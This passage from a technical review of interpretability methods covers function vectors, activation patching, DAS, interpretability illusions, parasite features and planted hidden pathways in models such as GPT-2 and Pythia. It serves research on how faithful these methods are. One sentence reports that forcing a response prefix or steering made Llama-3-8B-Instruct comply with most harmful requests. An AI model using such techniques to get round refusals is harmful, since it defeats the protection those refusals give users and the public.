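That steering vector was a function vector, a type that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced to explain how models pick up a task from examples. A prompt might list ten words with their antonyms and end with an eleventh word. To find the attention heads that carry the task, the researchers shuffled the answers in such prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated anything. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector for a task is the sum of these averages $\bar a_j$ over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of the most influential heads:

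$$v = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_j$$

Adding it to the final token about a third of the way through the network made models perform the task with no examples. Across six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 (70B)'s from 8.2% to 83.8%.

A natural interpretation is that the vector recreates the internal state that the examples would have produced. Shih and colleagues tested this with present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. They applied each edit to shuffled prompts and measured how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they patched in the final token's activation from the matching correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. An edit's effect is its average gain divided by the reference's average gain. Each edit below acts at only one layer.

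| Edit | Length compared with the natural change (Qwen / Llama) | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| function vector | 77 / 26 | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| function vector, shortened | 1 / 1 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| full replacement from the correct prompt | 1 / 1 | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| natural change, lengthened | 77 / 26 | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| average natural change on other prompts, lengthened | 77 / 26 | 0.613 | 0.085 |
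| function vector for another task | 77 / 26 | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| random direction | 77 / 26 | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct prompt and those on the shuffled prompt. The function vectors worked when they were 77 and 26 times as long as this change, but had almost no effect when they were the same length.

Comparing vectors of equal length gave opposite results in the two models. In Llama, only the task's own function vector had a clear positive effect, so its direction matters. In Qwen, three other directions did at least as well, including the function vector for a different task, and a random direction had about a third as much effect. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore hardly any evidence about the task's own vector in particular. Each model was tested on only one task and at one layer, so the difference may have more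 to do with the tasks or layers than with the models.

The drop at natural length is again about what a proportional response would give. For Qwen, dividing 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the measured result. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, while the measured result is 0.017 with an interval that reaches 0.035. The multiples of 77 and 26 also depend on the researchers' choice to scale the vectors by factors of 15 and 10 to get a strong effect.

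In another experiment, Shih and colleagues tested how long a function vector must stay in place. They added it at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed from it. The task-specific effect disappeared unless they waited until roughly layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, or 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama, to subtract it. The early layers evidently hadn't turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task.

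### What the site could have carried

The third row of the table shows a problem with the test. Full replacement failed too, even though it inserts the exact activation that the model produces when it performs the task. No edit that restores natural values at that layer and token could have done much better, so the failure of the shortened function vector gives almost no information about the vector.

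How the vectors were built suggests why. The heads that supplied them are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the researchers edited activations at layers 7 and 8. On a correct prompt, those heads add their outputs to the final token well after the edited layers. The earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt, so they gave the later heads no useful information. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task could be represented at other tokens or layers. They are right in their narrower conclusion that steering can succeed without recreating the model's natural activation at that site. But a fairer test of the vector would insert the heads' natural outputs at their own layers, as Todd and colleagues did when they selected the heads.

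An activation the model produces itself can be enough to make it perform a task, if it is patched in at the right site. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched the activation of a single token from a prompt with examples into a prompt with none. They first tried different layers and kept the best one, which was somewhere in the middle of the network. Across 18 tasks and several models, the patched models reached about 80–90% of the accuracy they achieve with examples, compared with about 10–20% when they had neither examples nor the patch. The patch also overrode contradictory examples. When the examples in LLaMA's prompt showed the past tense but the patch came from prompts about the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

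Some tasks have no such site. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran similar patches on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, the activation at the colon just before the answer carried the task well. On two counting tasks, patching it recovered less than half the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. Patches at most other tokens restored almost nothing, although classifiers could identify the task from those tokens nearly perfectly. When a prompt asked for several tasks in a row, the colon carried only the first, and information about the later ones appeared at the commas between the answers.

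A researcher should therefore try full replacement at the chosen site before testing a feature there. If full replacement works and the feature's natural value doesn't, as with the nicknames, something other than the feature carries the information. If full replacement also fails, the experiment doesn't show whether the feature carries it. For the 148 abstention pairs, the closest substitute for full replacement is the Gemma direction, which installed 0.27 at the same layer and token as the unknown-entity feature. The feature's 0.12 looks less bad by comparison.

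### Redundancy and shared work

Redundancy affects these scores even at a good site, as it does in ordinary patching. The table shows the scores for editing one of two equally important components.

| How the components combine | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| either one is enough | 1 | 0 |
| both are necessary | 0 | 1 |
| their effects add up | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model uses both components in all three cases. The Llama direction, at 0.89 and 0.07, resembles the first row, and the Gemma direction, at 0.27 and 0.61, is closer to the second. With ten components whose effects add up, each would score only 0.1 on both tests, close to the unknown-entity feature's results. Features that together account for a behaviour could therefore each fail when tested individually, and the 147 agreement features might have done so too.

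Rescue is meant to detect redundancy. An earlier edit can disable both redundant components, and restoring one then brings the behaviour back. For the Llama direction, rescue reversed only 26% of the damage. But the earlier edit had only reduced abstentions from 299 to 249 out of 400, so this figure is based on 13 responses. Che and Li also note that later layers may compensate for an edit, which would make the effects of both removal and rescue look weaker than they should.

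Removing a direction everywhere makes it harder for redundant copies of the information to compensate for the edit. Removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. These results are evidence that the model uses such directions, which the single-site test missed. However, removing a direction everywhere is a much larger edit, and it sets the value along that direction to a constant that may be unnatural for some inputs.

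### The most effective push is often too large

Restricting edits to natural values usually makes them less effective. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on unfamiliar facts, which made the models worse at recalling facts they had already known. The researchers then looked for single SAE features that could restore this recall through steering. The best feature for Llama 3.1 8B raised accuracy from 17.8% to 23.8%, compared with 33.3% for a version fine-tuned only on familiar facts. That version also got 72–87% of the recovered facts right, depending on the feature.

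For all 12 of the top features, the most effective repair was a push 1.9 to 4.1 times as long as the entire average difference between the healthy and the damaged model's activations. These pushes drove the features well past their healthy levels.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues attribute the overshoot to their unit of steering strength, which they had calibrated on other text, but that can't be the whole explanation. They tried strengths in small steps, and the smallest gave pushes shorter than the natural difference in every model. Longer pushes gave better accuracy. The search also favoured overshooting, since it first discarded every feature that didn't help at a fixed strength of about twice the natural difference. This would have removed any feature that works only at natural levels.

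Someone who wants to repair the model has good reason to accept the overshoot. The informative test of what the features do in the healthy model would set each feature to its healthy value and measure how much accuracy returns.

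## One-dimensional edits that succeed for the wrong reason

Restricting an edit to values the model produces itself limits how far it can push along a direction, but the researcher still has to choose the direction. If an optimiser searches for any direction that produces the right output, the resulting edit can change only one dimension, insert such a value, and still work through a hidden pathway.

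### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

Most such searches use DAS, the method that did well on the RAVEL benchmark. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to test whether a network implements a hypothesised algorithm. The algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as the order of the two names in a sentence. For each pair of an original and a donor input, the researcher works out what the algorithm would output on the original if that variable had its donor value. DAS then learns a subspace to patch so that the network gives the same output. To patch it, the researcher rotates both activations, copies the first few coordinates from the donor into the original, and rotates the result back. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network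 and the algorithm agree.

A small network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1, computes

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose the original is (0, 1) and the donor is (1, 1). Copying the first input from the donor should make the answer "true". Copying the neuron $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. But if the edit first rotates the hidden layer by 20 degrees, its coordinates are the inputs themselves, and copying the first one gives the right answer.

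DAS found perfect agreement in a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. It also found perfect agreement for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but further analysis showed that the subspace held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. A later version of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to patch.

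With a single dimension, the formula for a DAS edit reduces to

$$a' = a_s + v\,v^\top(a_t - a_s)$$

for some unit vector $v$. It changes one coordinate, it is never longer than full replacement, and it sets the value along $v$ to exactly what the donor produced. So it automatically meets several of the limits from earlier sections.

### An edit of length 1.41

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a one-dimensional edit can still mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between the two kinds of input, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second affects the output but is zero on every real input. The original activation is (−1, 0) and the donor activation is (1, 0).

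| What the patch replaces | Edit | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| first number | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | unchanged |
| second number | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | unchanged |
| component along the diagonal | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | changed |
| both numbers | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | unchanged |

The diagonal patch works because it uses $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$ both to measure the difference between the inputs and to add that difference back. The difference measured along $v$ comes entirely from the first number, but adding it back along $v$ changes the second number too. The edit has length 1.41, compared with 2 for full replacement.

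A tighter cap on the edit's size doesn't solve the problem. If $v$ makes an angle of 70 degrees with the first axis instead of 45, the edit is only 0.68 long but still raises the second number by 0.64.

Makelov and colleagues built a three-unit network in which this happens. Its hidden layer on input $x$ is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third unit carries the input to the output, and the first two are the axes from the table. With $x = -1$ and a donor input of 1, the diagonal patch changes the hidden layer to (0, 1, −1) and the output to 1. Patching the third unit also gives 1, so we can't tell from the output which of the two directions the network normally uses.

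### Name order in GPT-2

The feed-forward part of a layer in GPT-2 small expands 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W_{out}$ maps these back to 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space therefore have no effect on anything later, and they can serve as the first axis.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the two names at the final token of the name sentences. They searched the feed-forward neurons of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream just after that layer. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference, where 100% means the patch removes the model's preference for the right name. It also shows how often the model predicted the subject's name instead.

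| What the patch replaces | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| all feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction among them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| that direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the feed-forward neurons, the part that has no effect on later computation is whatever $W_{out}$ maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that has no effect on the three main name mover heads.

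The feed-forward results follow the pattern of the two-number example. Replacing all the neurons slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but replacing a single direction in their activations removed nearly half of that preference. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

The same thing happened with more dimensions. Patching a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the neurons lowered the logit difference by 62%. The researchers then split each of its directions into the ignored part and the rest, and patched the 200-dimensional space that these parts span. This lowered the logit difference by only 17%, even though the larger space contains the original subspace. In the residual stream, the same step left the effect about as large as before.

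Such directions probably exist in many layers. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, every feed-forward layer in between receives that signal, so some of its neurons will vary with it. Some combination of neurons will also write the signal's direction back to the stream, because $W_{out}$ can produce any vector there. DAS only has to find a direction that combines these two sets of neurons. Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the effect of the patch to the real layer's output. The direction DAS found in the random layer lowered the logit difference even more than the direction it found in the real layer.

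They found a similar pattern when they patched facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching one direction was often enough to change the answer, but not after they removed the part of that direction that $W_{out}$ ignores. Replacing the whole feed-forward activation had a negligible effect. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, one-dimensional edits closely approximate a well-known method for rewriting facts by changing $W_{out}$. This would explain why that method works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

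Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking more than the output. They confirmed that the heads known to send the name-order signal write along the direction they found there. That direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

### Whether ignored directions make an edit misleading

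*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". Activations vary across inputs in many directions, including some that later layers ignore. A direction that really carries a variable will therefore usually have an ignored part, and using that part does not by itself make an edit unfaithful.

This general point is right, but their main example for it is weak. They take the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, remove its ignored part, and calculate that the patch then keeps only 20% of its effect. But they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. When Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one, the patch keeps its full effect. The misleading diagonal also keeps its full effect with rescaling, and 40% without it, because this network's output depends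 on only one direction of the hidden layer. The test therefore can't identify the faithful direction in the toy network with or without rescaling, but this is little evidence about GPT-2, where $W_{out}$ passes on 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also treat flipping 4.2% of predictions as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference here was about 3.3, so a 46.7% fall reduces the odds from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Their results show that the flip rate can miss components that matter. No direction in any single head of layer 8 flipped predictions, although two of those heads help supply the name-order signal.

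Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to find a direction that returns the donor's answer. Many directions could do that without representing anything about landmarks.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues flipped 70% of predictions by editing the residual stream and 4% by editing the feed-forward neurons, and they too conclude that those neurons carry hardly any information about name order. The groups disagree about what it would mean for such an edit to work well. Wu and colleagues would see it as interesting evidence of latent causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues would see a direction the model doesn't use.

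The best evidence that the model doesn't use the direction on ordinary sentences is that replacing the whole layer fails, a result that doesn't depend on how much of the direction later layers ignore. But this evidence also has a gap, because the layer could carry name order twice, with the two copies cancelling. In the two-number example, patches along (1, 1) and (1, −1) have opposite effects on the output, and together they amount to full replacement. Makelov and colleagues find this explanation implausible, because even random weights produce such pairs and because the cancellation would have to happen in every layer between two communicating components. That is a reasonable judgement about simplicity, but no experiment has ruled out the alternative.

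### Linking a subject's gender to the number of a verb

Removing the directions that later layers ignore can't expose a misleading edit if those layers use the first axis for something else. Sutter, Yao and colleagues study this more general case in *Parasite Features* (2026). They call a direction discriminative if it separates two kinds of input, and steering if moving along it changes the output in a predictable way. A parasite feature joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction that the model doesn't normally connect to it.

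One thought experiment starts with an ordinary English language model and adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A patch along the diagonal between this neuron and the direction for verb number would make the subject's gender determine whether the verb is singular or plural. The patched model would then appear to follow a rule that English doesn't have.

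Such links are easier to make when the search may use any invertible linear map instead of only rotations. For one dimension, the edit becomes

$$a' = a_s + \big(r^\top(a_t - a_s)\big)\,w.$$

The edit measures the difference between the inputs along $r$ and adds that amount along $w$. Under a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. Under a general linear map, they only have to satisfy $r^\top w = 1$. In the two-number example, $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 5)$ satisfy this and turn the difference of 2 into the edit (2, 10), which is about five times as long as full replacement. A cap on the edit's size relative to full replacement would rule this edit out, but in a real activation full replacement also changes thousands of other dimensions, so the same cap would be much looser.

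Sutter and colleagues prove that some linear map makes the network match the false rule on every pair of inputs, provided that three conditions hold:

- A steering direction exists, with a threshold on each side beyond which the output is settled.
- A discriminative direction separates the two kinds of input with a clear margin.
- Inputs of the same kind lie close enough together along the discriminative direction, compared with the distance between activations and the steering thresholds. The two directions also can't be parallel.

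The last condition is needed because the map multiplies every difference along the discriminative direction by the same factor. Suppose the two kinds of input are at least 2 apart along that direction, every activation is at −3 on the steering direction, and the thresholds are at −1 and 1. A patch between different kinds has to move the activation by more than 4, so the factor must exceed 2. A patch between inputs of the same kind must move the activation by less than 2, or the activation could leave the region where the output is settled. The map can meet both requirements only if inputs of the same kind are less than 1 apart along the discriminative direction. The paper gives stricter conditions under which even a rotation would work.

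The researchers tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B by applying a rotation, then a linear map on the first two coordinates, and patching the first coordinate. On new sentences, this edit made the subject's gender control the verb's number across many layers, more strongly and consistently than rotations alone did. In another test, on Llama 3.1 8B, they linked a sentence's topic to its sentiment. Switching between food and entertainment made the target label, "positive" or "negative", 37 times more probable relative to the other label.

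For a one-dimensional patch, their map allows everything that a general linear map does, because any two vectors $r$ and $w$ lie in some plane and the rotation can select that plane. They describe the map as only slightly more expressive than a rotation, which is true of the class as a whole.

### Carrying the one

Finding the gender rule does little harm, because nobody would propose it as an explanation of a real model. The researchers' second main case is more worrying, because *MIB* had proposed the carry variable as a plausible part of how a model adds. Llama 3.1 8B completes "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with 91, which requires carrying a one. Patching in the carry variable from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where nothing carries, should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't do this reliably, but the more flexible map could.

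The researchers then trained the same map to make the carry change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each. No sensible method of addition has a carry that adds 7, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this representation of the carry.

Removing the two-dimensional subspace supported the same conclusion. Addition accuracy was 98.8% after the removal, compared with 99.1% for the unedited model and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces. As with other removal tests, redundancy in the model could hide a real contribution from the subspace. The model may also represent the carry in some other way that this map didn't capture.

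To see how the edit worked, Sutter and colleagues plotted an "intervention landscape". They moved prompts to points across the plane of the two edited coordinates, coloured each point by how the output changed, and marked where unedited prompts lie.

| | Subject–verb agreement in number | Gender rule and carry |
|---|---|---|
| where unedited prompts lie | each kind lies in the region that produces its own output | both kinds lie in a region where the output doesn't change |
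| what separates the two kinds | the direction that changes the output | a direction perpendicular to it |

The landscape also predicts the effect of a patch that copies both coordinates instead of one. With ordinary agreement, the patch moves a singular prompt to where the plural prompts lie, so the verb should change. With the gender rule or the carry, it moves the prompt to the other group within a region where the output doesn't change, so the output should stay the same. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, where patching 200 dimensions had less effect than patching 100 of them.

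The diagnosis is limited because Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a link between "causally independent" directions but give only informal conditions for independence. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but a carry does change the tens digit, so the case against the carry feature depends on the landscape, the false amounts and the removal test together.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

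The problem gets worse if the map can bend the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered edits that transform the activation with any invertible function $\phi$, replace some of the resulting coordinates, and apply the inverse:

$$a' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{coordinates of } \phi(a_s), \text{ some replaced by those of } \phi(a_t)\big)$$

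They proved that, with no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- different inputs always produce different activations
- some activation at each layer can produce each output
- the network has enough room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order

If every activation identifies its input, $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. It can compute the algorithm's output from the two inputs, then return an activation that makes the network produce that output. The algorithm's computation then happens in $\phi$ rather than in the network.

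Sutter and colleagues showed that an optimiser can learn such maps in practice. Their algorithm for the name sentences first determines the order of the names and then outputs the right one. They tried to match it to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a small invertible neural network as $\phi$. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task when trained, but the map reached 100% agreement with untrained, randomly initialised models of every size.

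When the researchers repeated the equality task from an earlier experiment with rotations, agreement was high in the network's first layers and much lower in the third, which suggested where the network computes the equalities. With the more flexible non-linear map, agreement was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where that computation happens.

The learned maps worked on new sentences that used the names from training, but failed on sentences with new names. Testing on new names catches this kind of overfitting. Makelov and colleagues had tested the one-dimensional edits in GPT-2 on new names, but that test didn't reveal that the edits succeeded for the wrong reason.

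### Limiting the complexity of the map

Counting the patched dimensions ignores all the freedom in choosing the map. The cost in bits makes this visible. For a one-dimensional patch of an activation with 4,096 numbers, at 7 bits per number:

| What the researcher may choose | What has to be specified | Approximate cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| one neuron | its position | 12 |
| a rotation | the vector $v$ | 28,672 |
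| a linear map | the vectors $r$ and $w$ | 57,344 |
| a neural network | all of its weights | depends on its size |

The edit count is 1 in every row, so a fair penalty would cover the map as well as the edit, just as it has to cover the dictionary when researchers edit features.

Nobody has a principled way to set that penalty. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a sufficiently complex classifier can learn a task itself instead of showing what the activations encode. Sutter and colleagues list several responses from that debate, such as plotting accuracy against complexity or measuring the probe's description length, but none settled it. In their experiments, agreement under linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while agreement under the most flexible maps was nearly perfect throughout. They see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear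 maps, but can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests partial remedies, such as requiring separate variables to use separate parts of the network and changing several variables at once, which could expose maps that only work one variable at a time. Neither remedy guarantees that the map is simple, and the paper leaves that problem to future work. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement under every intervention doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

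It is more practical to run the same search where it ought to fail, either on a randomly initialised network or with a false rule. If a map reaches 97% for a carry that adds 10 and 97% for a carry that adds 7, the first result is very weak evidence of understanding. This control accounts for the map's flexibility, so the researcher doesn't need to choose a penalty for it.

Limiting the map to rotations isn't enough, since the edit of length 1.41 uses a rotation. After a one-dimensional patch succeeds, a researcher should also patch larger subspaces that contain the direction, starting with the two-dimensional subspace spanned by its ignored part and its remaining part. If the effect disappears when the patch includes more of the donor's activation, either the model doesn't use the direction or something else normally cancels it. In both cases, the success of the smaller edit doesn't explain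 how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.

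## Distance from natural activations as a warning sign

In the two-number example from the last section, the second number is zero on every real input, and the misleading patch sets it to 1. A full list of the activations the network produces would show that the patched one never occurs. Nobody has such a list for a language model, but a researcher can run many prompts, save the activations, and measure how far an edited activation lies from the nearest saved ones. If hidden pathways respond only to activations the model never produces, a small distance should make an edit more trustworthy.

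### Almost every edit leaves the natural set

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that partial patches tend to produce activations that the model doesn't produce naturally. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, which includes the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its natural range. Patching coordinates is guaranteed to stay inside the natural set only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. A convex set meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

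They also tested three common edits on Llama-based models: adding a difference between average activations, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and patching with DAS. For each edit, they measured the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the edited activations would have to move to match a set of natural ones. All three distances were larger than the distance between sets of natural activations.

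If an activation counts as natural only when some prompt produces it exactly, steering almost surely produces unnatural activations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a model with a limited context can read only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are separate points in a continuous space. A random vector therefore has zero probability of moving one of them exactly onto another. They proved the same for steering vectors built from average differences, for almost any weights the model could have. Even a vector designed to produce an exact match at one token almost surely fails to produce one at the next.

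The theorem doesn't cover how close steered activations are to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Even adding a billionth to one coordinate would almost surely give an activation that no prompt produces. Their experiments give a little evidence about closeness. On three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, an algorithm that tries every token in turn recovered the prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token of steered ones. When they instead accepted the closest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. So steering had not moved the activations close to those of some other prompt.

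The result is also about activations, not behaviour. Forcing Llama-3-8B-Instruct to begin its response with "Here", without editing its activations, made it comply with 93% of harmful requests, compared with 99% under steering.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen grouped prompts by task, answer and length, took the differences between activations within each group, and measured how much of a steering edit lay outside the span of those differences. The median was 99.94% to 99.97% of the edit's length in four models. But no group had more than eleven prompts, so the span had at most ten dimensions. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have at least 99.3% of its length outside such a span. The high percentages are therefore weak evidence that the edits lie outside the full set of natural activations, and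 Guo and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

If the prompts never vary along some direction, two models could agree on every prompt and still respond in opposite ways to an edit along it. Correlations between features and behaviour on those prompts can't show which response to expect, but the model's gradients can, at least for small edits. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its sign in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the activations. This supports the earlier suspicion that researchers who plan to edit features should choose them by their causal role.

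### Harmless and harmful departures

Nearly every edit moves activations outside the natural set, so a researcher needs to know which departures matter. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, as with changes to GPT-2's feed-forward neurons that $W_{out}$ maps to zero. A departure can also be harmless along a direction that later layers do use. If they use only the sign of one coordinate, an edit can give that coordinate a value that never occurs alongside the other coordinates' values on real inputs, and the output will stay the same as long as the sign does.

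A harmful departure triggers a hidden pathway. Their example is a small network with three hidden units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if its units sum to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The edit adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class B activation.

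| Input | Activation | Hidden units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |
| A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | A |
| B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | B |
| B, first kind, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | A |
| B, second kind, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | A |

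The edit works on both kinds of input. On the first kind, it works only through $u_3$, which is inactive on every natural input. On the second kind, the hidden units take exactly the values they would for a natural A. Yet both edited activations lie 0.87 from the nearest natural one, so we can't use distance to distinguish the two cases.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an edited activation back onto the region between the target class's natural activations. In the harmful case, this returns the answer to "B", which they take as confirmation that the departure caused the flip. But the projection also undoes the second flip, which used an ordinary unit, because both edited activations project to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). This point is the average of the two natural A activations, and the network classifies it as B.

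A harmful departure can also stay hidden until the context changes. An extended version of the network has a third answer, "C", and a context value that favours it. After the edit on the first kind of B, the network answers "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is above. Without the edit, it would answer "C" only above 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

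### Penalising departure during training

To reduce departures, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each edit they collect natural activations from inputs where the algorithm's variables have the values that the edit is supposed to produce. With $\bar h$ as the average of these and $h'$ as the edited activation, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\|h' - \bar h\|^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(h', \bar h).$$

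On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the edits. On artificial data, a variant that applies the penalty only within the patched subspaces cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting subspaces transferred better to classes held out of training.

The penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and Grant and colleagues say that shrinking a departure doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. The penalty also needs natural inputs with the right combination of values, which can be rare. In the small network, there is also a problem with pulling an edit towards the average A activation, because the network doesn't treat that point as A.

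### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Toy networks can show that distance might fail as a warning sign, but not how often it does in a language model. To measure that, a researcher has to know which successful edits used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Liu and Chen solved this problem by building the pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

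Each planted unit reads the input $x$ to the feed-forward part of a layer after the edited one, at the final token. It computes

$$\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b),$$

where $u$ is a chosen direction and $b$ is slightly higher than the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. But an edit that pushes $u \cdot x$ past the threshold switches the unit on, and the unit then pushes the model towards one of the answers. Each configuration had 24 such units. Half used directions along which the input varies a lot, which an edit can reach by overshooting, and half used directions along which it barely varies.

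The planted units could act on the model in four ways:

| Type of pathway | Where the units write | Does any single neuron leave its natural range? |
|---|---|---|
| silent | directly towards an answer or a random token | yes, the new unit itself |
| hijack | into one existing neuron | yes |
| distributed | into 64 existing neurons | yes |
| in-range | into 128 existing neurons, each capped | no, only the combination is unusual |

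To label an edit, Liu and Chen run it once with the planted units on and once with them off. If the edit produces the intended answer only when the units are on, it succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They tested 1,405,500 edits across 928 configurations, some without planted units. The edits included full replacement, steering with average differences at various strengths, and several versions of DAS.

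### Distance among successful edits

Liu and Chen score each warning sign by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the sign is higher for a randomly chosen successful edit that used the wrong mechanism than for a randomly chosen successful edit that didn't. A perfect sign scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

One simple measure is the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. Another, local-PCA distance, is the distance from the edited activation to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. A score of 0.21 means the wrong-mechanism edit is closer to natural activations in 79% of pairs. Neither scored above 0.62 on either task. The variance-scaled Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with scores from 0.28 in Qwen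 to 0.82 in GPT-2.

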